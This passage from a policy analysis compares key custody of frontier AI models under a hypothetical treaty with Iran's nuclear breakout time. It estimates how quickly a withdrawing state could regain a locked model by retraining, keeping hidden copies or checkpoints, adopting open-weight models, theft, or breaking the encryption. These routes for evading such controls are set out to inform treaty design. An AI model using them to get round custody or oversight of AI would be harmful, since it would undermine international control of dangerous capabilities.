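Leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and the new chips would take about another four years to become widespread, according to estimates cited in the taxonomy. A working system would therefore arrive between late 2031 and 2034. Such controls can be imposed because chipmaking is concentrated in a few countries, but the taxonomy estimates that this concentration could erode between about 2032 and 2036. The controlled chips might therefore become common just as states became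 able to do without them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption is a bigger obstacle than engineering. Recent events in the United States give this some support. In November 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips sold abroad. The semiconductor industry's association had called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but one of the bill's sponsors said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

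Locating a chip is much easier than making it stop working unless foreign states sign. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill does not require technology, since periodic inspections would satisfy it. The text she quotes covers only chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries, so it would give no other government any say over the chips in American data centres.

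## How long a leaving state would need to regain the capability

In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the United States and its partners set limits on Iran's nuclear programme so that it would need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, a period known as breakout time. An AI treaty could set a similar target for a state that leaves. Iran's breakout time later fell below a year, for reasons that also bear on what a custodian of AI keys could achieve.

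### Iran's year

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by removing the heavier atoms. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while weapons use about 90 per cent. A state's breakout time depends on its centrifuges and on how much uranium it has already partly enriched.

Starting with partly enriched uranium saves a state more time than one might expect from the percentages. Suppose centrifuges start with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and remove only the other atoms. About 190 atoms remain when the uranium is enriched to 3.67 per cent, 12 at 60 per cent and 8 at 90 per cent. A state with uranium at 60 per cent has therefore done nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent.

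The deal restricted Iran's centrifuges and limited its stockpile to 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, enriched to 3.67 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), these limits would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years.

On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with more than 25,000 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of low-enriched uranium. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, said in *Secretary of State Kerry's Update on Progress Toward Implementation Day of JCPOA* that the nuclear deal as a whole would raise breakout time from less than 90 days to a year. WGBH's *Iran ships over 25k pounds of uranium to Russia* (2015) quotes him as saying that this shipment alone had more than tripled breakout time from two to three months. Without the limits on centrifuges, Iran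 could soon have replaced the uranium it had shipped.

In May 2018 President Donald Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, making it the first party to leave. Iran had sent most of its enriched uranium abroad, partly in return for relief from American sanctions. When the United States reimposed those sanctions, Iran did not get the uranium back.

An AI treaty could repeat this mistake if its exit clause covered only the leaving state's key. Suppose the United States and China both deposit keys and the United States then leaves. China, still a member, would have its best model locked while its main rival was free to train a new one. The treaty would have to specify when the remaining members may recover their own keys, including after a lawful exit.

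Iran responded by rebuilding its stock of enriched uranium. It began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and stopped the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. That June, the Carnegie Endowment (2021) thought Iran could conceivably produce enough material for a weapon in a few months. By March 2022, less than four years after the American exit, a State Department official estimated that this would take as little as one week. In May 2025, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated "probably less than one week."

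American officials expected that even if Iran returned to the deal and met all its obligations, its breakout time would be shorter than the original year, because it had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that nobody could erase that knowledge. Engineers who have trained a frontier model would similarly remember how they did it, whatever happened to the key.

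The Iranian figures covered only the time needed to produce uranium. Building a working device might have taken several more months or a year, though Iran could have done some of that work at the same time. The figures also assumed that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government once thought a secret plant more likely. An estimate for a locked AI model would be similarly incomplete if it left out hidden copies.

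### Iran in December 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and began attacking the country again in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent just before the first attacks. The agency cannot say how much there is now, or where it is. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, believes the uranium is still in the country. In March Iran's foreign minister said it was under rubble and that Iran did not plan to dig it out, but satellite images had shown regular traffic around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored much of the uranium.

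Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA Board's November meeting. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the agency does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the 2025 bombing began.

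No public estimate of Iran's current breakout time is reliable. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) relays a Reuters report that American intelligence put the time to build a complete weapon at 9 to 12 months, up from 3 to 6 before the 2025 strikes. If those figures are right, the bombing added about six months. It also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium.

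Iran has threatened to leave the NPT but has not done so. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). On 1 November he linked withdrawal to renewed fighting, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). On 23 November the foreign ministry said Iran was still a party and had not decided to withdraw, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. The same day, the Israeli site NEWSru reported that the head of the security committee in Iran's parliament had said members were ready to pass an exit law urgently.

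The treaty's three months' notice would be little protection in such a case. With the plants it had in May 2025, Iran could have produced enough uranium for a bomb within a week of giving notice.

### Routes back to a working model

Suppose a state joins an AI treaty when it already has a model that took 5×10²⁶ operations to train, about as many as the largest training runs of 2025 used, by Epoch AI's estimate. When the state later leaves the treaty, it has 100,000 AI chips in its own data centres, and a custodian abroad holds the model's key.

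A leaving state could regain a comparable model in six ways: getting its key back, running a hidden copy, training the model again, adopting an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights), buying or stealing a model, or breaking the encryption. The quickest of these determines the breakout time.

A leaving state could use a returned key or a hidden copy within perhaps a day or two, since it has the chips. It would have a hidden copy only if it decided, when it joined, that keeping one was worth the risk of detection. How long the other four routes would take is harder to estimate.

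### Training the model again

The time for a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips can usefully perform each second:

T = C / (n × p × u),

where C is the training compute, n the number of chips, p the operations each chip can perform per second, and u the fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice. An NVIDIA H100 manages about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision long used for training. With 100,000 of them at 40 per cent use,

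T = 5×10²⁶ / (10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25×10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. At 30 per cent use the run takes 193 days, and at 50 per cent it takes 116. Arithmetic at lower precision, which many developers now use, roughly doubles the speed of the same chips and would cut the 145 days to about 72.

The inputs have grown since 2025. Developers seldom publish figures for their newest models, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If the number of operations rose at the same rate, a leading 2026 model would take between 10²⁷ and 1.75×10²⁷ operations. The number could be higher because the cost of each operation tends to fall.

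Data centres have grown too. Finke's scenario involves a gigawatt-scale site. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100s, so a gigawatt would power about a million. The table is based on the same speed and 40 per cent use as the first example.

| Training compute | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×10²⁶ (largest runs of 2025) | 4 years | 145 days | 14 days |
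| 10²⁷ (2026, low estimate) | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1.75×10²⁷ (2026, high estimate) | 14 years | 506 days | 51 days |

A state with a gigawatt of chips could therefore replace even a 2026 model in about seven weeks.

These times cover one successful training run. Developers also need to run experiments, recover from failed runs, and train the raw model further to make it a useful product. If this extra work took as much computing as the main run, the total would rise from 145 days to 290. But a state that has already built the model has done most of the experiments, and its engineers still have their notes, code and data. As in Iran's case, the second attempt should be quicker than the first.

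Partly trained copies of the model could save even more time. Developers store these at intervals during training so that they can recover from a crash. If the state kept one from 80 per cent of the way through, it would have only a fifth of the run left, or 29 days in the first example. Such a copy resembles uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because most of the work is already done. A treaty that required the state to deposit only the finished model's key would not cover these copies.

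Training also becomes more efficient, so developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency triples each year, the 145-day run needs a ninth of the computing after two years and takes about 16 days. At that rate, keeping an old model's keys in custody soon provides much less protection, even if the state adds no chips.

The time needed also depends on how much of the old capability the state wants to regain. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10²⁴. With 100,000 chips, the main training run for a model of that size would take between 28 and 35 hours. If a model of that size is already dangerous, locking up a larger one would barely delay the state.

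### Limits on chips and research

Halving the number of chips doubles the retraining time, and removing 99 per cent of them extends the example run from 145 days to 40 years. The withdrawal article in the draft by Scher and colleagues would go further, leaving a departing state with only small groups of chips outside monitored sites. A single group of 16 H100s would need about 2,500 years to repeat the run. Even a hundred such groups together would need 25 years, so the state would do better to buy or make new chips.

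Limits on research affect how quickly the required computing falls. Scher and colleagues would prohibit some work on more efficient training and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. If these limits slowed efficiency gains from threefold a year to 1.2-fold, the 145-day run would still take about 100 days after two years instead of 16.

Chips are easier to police than research. Inspectors can count and remove chips, but a better training method may fit in a short paper, and its inventor can remember it. If researchers outside the treaty publish such a method, the departing state can use it too. A treaty that relies on retraining being slow therefore needs to reduce the number of chips over time. Otherwise, better methods will shorten the delay even if no one breaks a rule.

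The Iran nuclear deal limited both the enriched uranium stockpile and the centrifuges that could replace it. Key custody alone is like shipping out the uranium and leaving every centrifuge running. A leaving state would lose its fastest route to regaining the capability, but building a replacement would take no longer than before.

### Open-weight substitutes

A state that cannot open its own model may be able to download someone else's. Kimi K3, for example, would take hours to copy over a fast connection, and the state would need only a small fraction of its 100,000 chips to run it.

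Kimi K3's value as a substitute depends on the task. British and American government evaluators tested it on 41 recently discovered flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. But it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes. The most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, although the evaluators had switched off some of those models' safeguards to measure their capabilities.

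Such a model might be good enough for a state that wanted to write software or analyse documents, but probably not for one that left the treaty to gain a military advantage in cyberspace. The comparison dates from July 2026, and developers have had several months since then to improve both kinds of model.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones limits how long custody can delay a leaving state. If open models reach the locked model's level six months after the state leaves, custody can delay the state by at most six months, even if the key has been destroyed and the state has no chips to spare for training.

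A broad treaty would change this, because it would stop members' developers from training or publishing better models. L might then be very long, though it would still depend on outsiders. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years. These are rough estimates, and an outsider that caught up might keep its weights private, but they suggest that a narrow treaty would quickly lose its effect on a member that left.

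Banning publication would not remove models that are already public. Woodward and Rogoyski find that relying on open weights is politically riskier than most people assume, because governments may restrict future releases. A state that expects such restrictions can download every good model before it gives notice of withdrawal.

### Buying or stealing a model

A state stealing the model could copy it quickly, since a 2-terabyte file takes under five hours to move at one gigabit per second. Gaining access could take years, or an insider could provide it in an afternoon, and an intelligence service could begin long before its government announced a withdrawal. Theft is therefore almost impossible to include in a breakout estimate except as a permanent risk.

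If other members' models were also in custody, a thief would find mainly encrypted files. Better targets would be developers outside the treaty and any hidden copies other members had kept. Under a hold rule, the thief could also try to steal the leaver's own key, since this would take only 32 bytes or enough key shares to rebuild them.

Buying access is quicker but less dependable. A company could let the state use a model over the internet within a day, but the company's government could end the arrangement just as fast, as happened to foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. The state could also rent chips abroad and train a model there. But the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power that frontier developers use, so if both stayed in the treaty, the state would have few other large suppliers.

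### Breaking the encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

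OpenAI and Anthropic named no algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that they will not publish their methods. The companies say their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute. These newer standards are designed to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics.

The weaknesses are probably in older forms of public-key cryptography, though this is only an inference from the fact that the post-quantum standards replace them. The statement neither suggests nor rules out a flaw in the ordinary ciphers used to encrypt large files.

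Even after the custodian erases its private key, a leaving state could recover a locked model by breaking the public-key cryptography. The weights are encrypted with a small key, and the custodian's public key protects only that small key. The computer may store the encrypted small key beside the encrypted weights. If so, a state that later broke the public-key method could decrypt the small key and use it to decrypt the whole model. Someone who had recorded the encrypted small key as it was sent to the custodian could do the same.

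Most organisations can respond to a weak cipher by switching to a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. Re-encrypting the encrypted model file would not solve the problem for a custodian, because the state may have other copies under the old cipher and no duty to hand them over.

Destroying the key therefore keeps the state from decrypting the file only as long as the cipher remains secure. Suppose each of the state's 100,000 chips could try 10¹⁵ keys a second, which is far faster than any real chip. If a flaw in the cipher reduced the number of possible keys to 2¹²⁸, trying them all would still take about 100 billion years, but if it reduced the number to 2⁸⁰, trying them all would take less than three and a half hours. The state would only have to keep the encrypted file until someone found such a serious flaw.

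Threshold sharing does not solve this problem, because an attacker who breaks the cipher does not need the shares. Encrypting the model twice, using separate keys and ciphers based on unrelated mathematics, would help more, because the state would have to break both. The custodian should use post-quantum methods from the start wherever it needs public-key cryptography, and should avoid leaving an encrypted copy of the small key with the state.

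If a state takes ten years to break the encryption on a model file, the file's value will depend on how much AI has improved in the meantime. If developers have kept improving their models, the file will be mostly of historical interest. But the model may still be close to the best in the world if the treaty has halted progress, so a more successful treaty needs encryption that lasts longer.

### The three rules compared

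The rule makes no difference to breakout time if the leaving state has a hidden copy. Otherwise, the state's best alternative to the key is usually to retrain the model, at least until an open model is equally capable.

Under a return rule, a state that obeys the treaty to the end gets its model back about a day after the notice period expires. If the custodian destroys the key, the state has to retrain, which adds 145 days in the main example. If the custodian holds the key, the state faces the same added 145 days unless the custodian releases it sooner.

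A state might secretly begin retraining on the day it gives notice. Destroying the key would then delay it only by the retraining time left when a return rule would have given the key back. The table counts notice periods of 3, 4 and 12 months as 90, 120 and 365 days. The retraining times assume 100,000 chips, except for the 51-day run, which assumes a million.

| Retraining time | Extra delay from destruction if the state waits until it has left | If it starts on notice: 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
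|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 days (2025 model, two years of efficiency gains) | 16 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 days (2026 model, high estimate) | 51 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 145 days (2025 model) | 145 days | 55 days | 25 days | 0 |
| 506 days (2026 model, high estimate) | 506 days | 416 days | 386 days | 141 days |

The longer the notice period, the less destroying the key does to slow a state that cheats while it is leaving. With 12 months' notice, the state would finish the 145-day training run more than seven months before its legal exit, and the rule for the key would hardly matter. The long notice period would still be useful if inspectors could stop the run. They would probably notice it, because 100,000 chips use about 100 megawatts, ten times the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

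The custodian's bargaining power under a hold rule also shrinks as the state retrains. Getting the key back would save the state 145 days on the first day of retraining, 45 days on day 100, and nothing once the run was over. If the members want inspections in exchange for the key, they have to make the offer early. A rule to return the key after three years would be of almost no use to a state that could retrain in five months.

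The same rule would be much stronger against a state with 10,000 chips. The state would need four years to repeat the example run, so a key returned after three years would still save it a year, unless better methods or an open-weight model had made the old model redundant.

### What other states could do in the interval

Restoring the remaining members' own models could take a day or two if enough holders of key shares cooperated. This is the most direct response to a departure, but it would mean that one withdrawal led to every model in the system being unlocked. Members might therefore prefer to recover only some of the models, or to wait until inspectors or satellite images confirmed that the departing state was training.

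Members could also stop selling chips to the leaving state, but this would take effect slowly. A state that already has 100,000 working chips can finish a 145-day training run without buying any more. An embargo would matter more if the state needed to expand its data centres, or if retraining took years and its chips began to wear out.

Defensive work takes months even for organisations with strong reasons to hurry. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the cryptographic weaknesses before anyone else outside the US government and had the resources to act. They still expect to need until some time in the first half of 2027 to move all their systems, though the most important ones will be ready sooner. Counting from the date of their statement, 145 days would end in late April. A government trying to protect hospitals, power companies and banks from a model's cyber attacks would probably take longer,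 and a delay of 16 days would barely give it time to set priorities.

Diplomacy can easily take up a whole notice period, as it did in the Security Council after North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members of an AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance on penalties that would start automatically when a state gave notice or began a prohibited run.

Some governments might consider sabotage or force to delay a leaving state. The estimates for Iran suggest that a large bombing campaign set back a programme with a few known sites by around six months. An attack on data centres might cause a longer delay, because chips are harder to replace than buildings, but it could not destroy weights that the state had copied elsewhere. Attacking the United States or China would also risk nuclear war.

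### When a delay is worth having

Custody of the key alone delays a state with plenty of chips from regaining the capability, but does not prevent it. Custody could deny the capability for much longer to a state that has few chips, cannot buy more, and has neither a hidden copy nor a good open-weight substitute, but it does not ensure any of these conditions.

The delay is useful if the other members can get something done before it ends. Four months might be enough to negotiate the state's return, patch the most important software and recover a few keys. The delay would help much less if the members spent it arguing about whether the withdrawal was valid. The United States and its partners wanted Iran's breakout time to be a year largely because that was long enough for inspectors to notice a violation and for governments to agree on a response.

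A short delay could also matter in a race. If efficiency improves threefold a year and the other members are free to do research, they will be about 55 per cent more efficient after 145 days, while the leaver would only have returned to its old level. In Aarne and Petrie's stability model this would lower the leaver's chance of winning, so the prospect of a delay might discourage some states from leaving.

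The same delay does harm if the state left because an outsider is racing ahead. Keeping the leaving state's model locked would give the outsider 145 more days, which might worry the remaining members as much as it worries the leaving state. They would have good reason to return the key early, if the custodian still had it.

The value of the delay also differs greatly between members. With a million chips, the United States or China might replace a locked model in a few weeks, so custody would mostly provide a warning. A country with 10,000 chips could lose the use of its best model for years. It could reasonably object that a uniform rule was much harsher on the states with the least computing power, and ask for a supply of chips or access to an approved model in return for its key.
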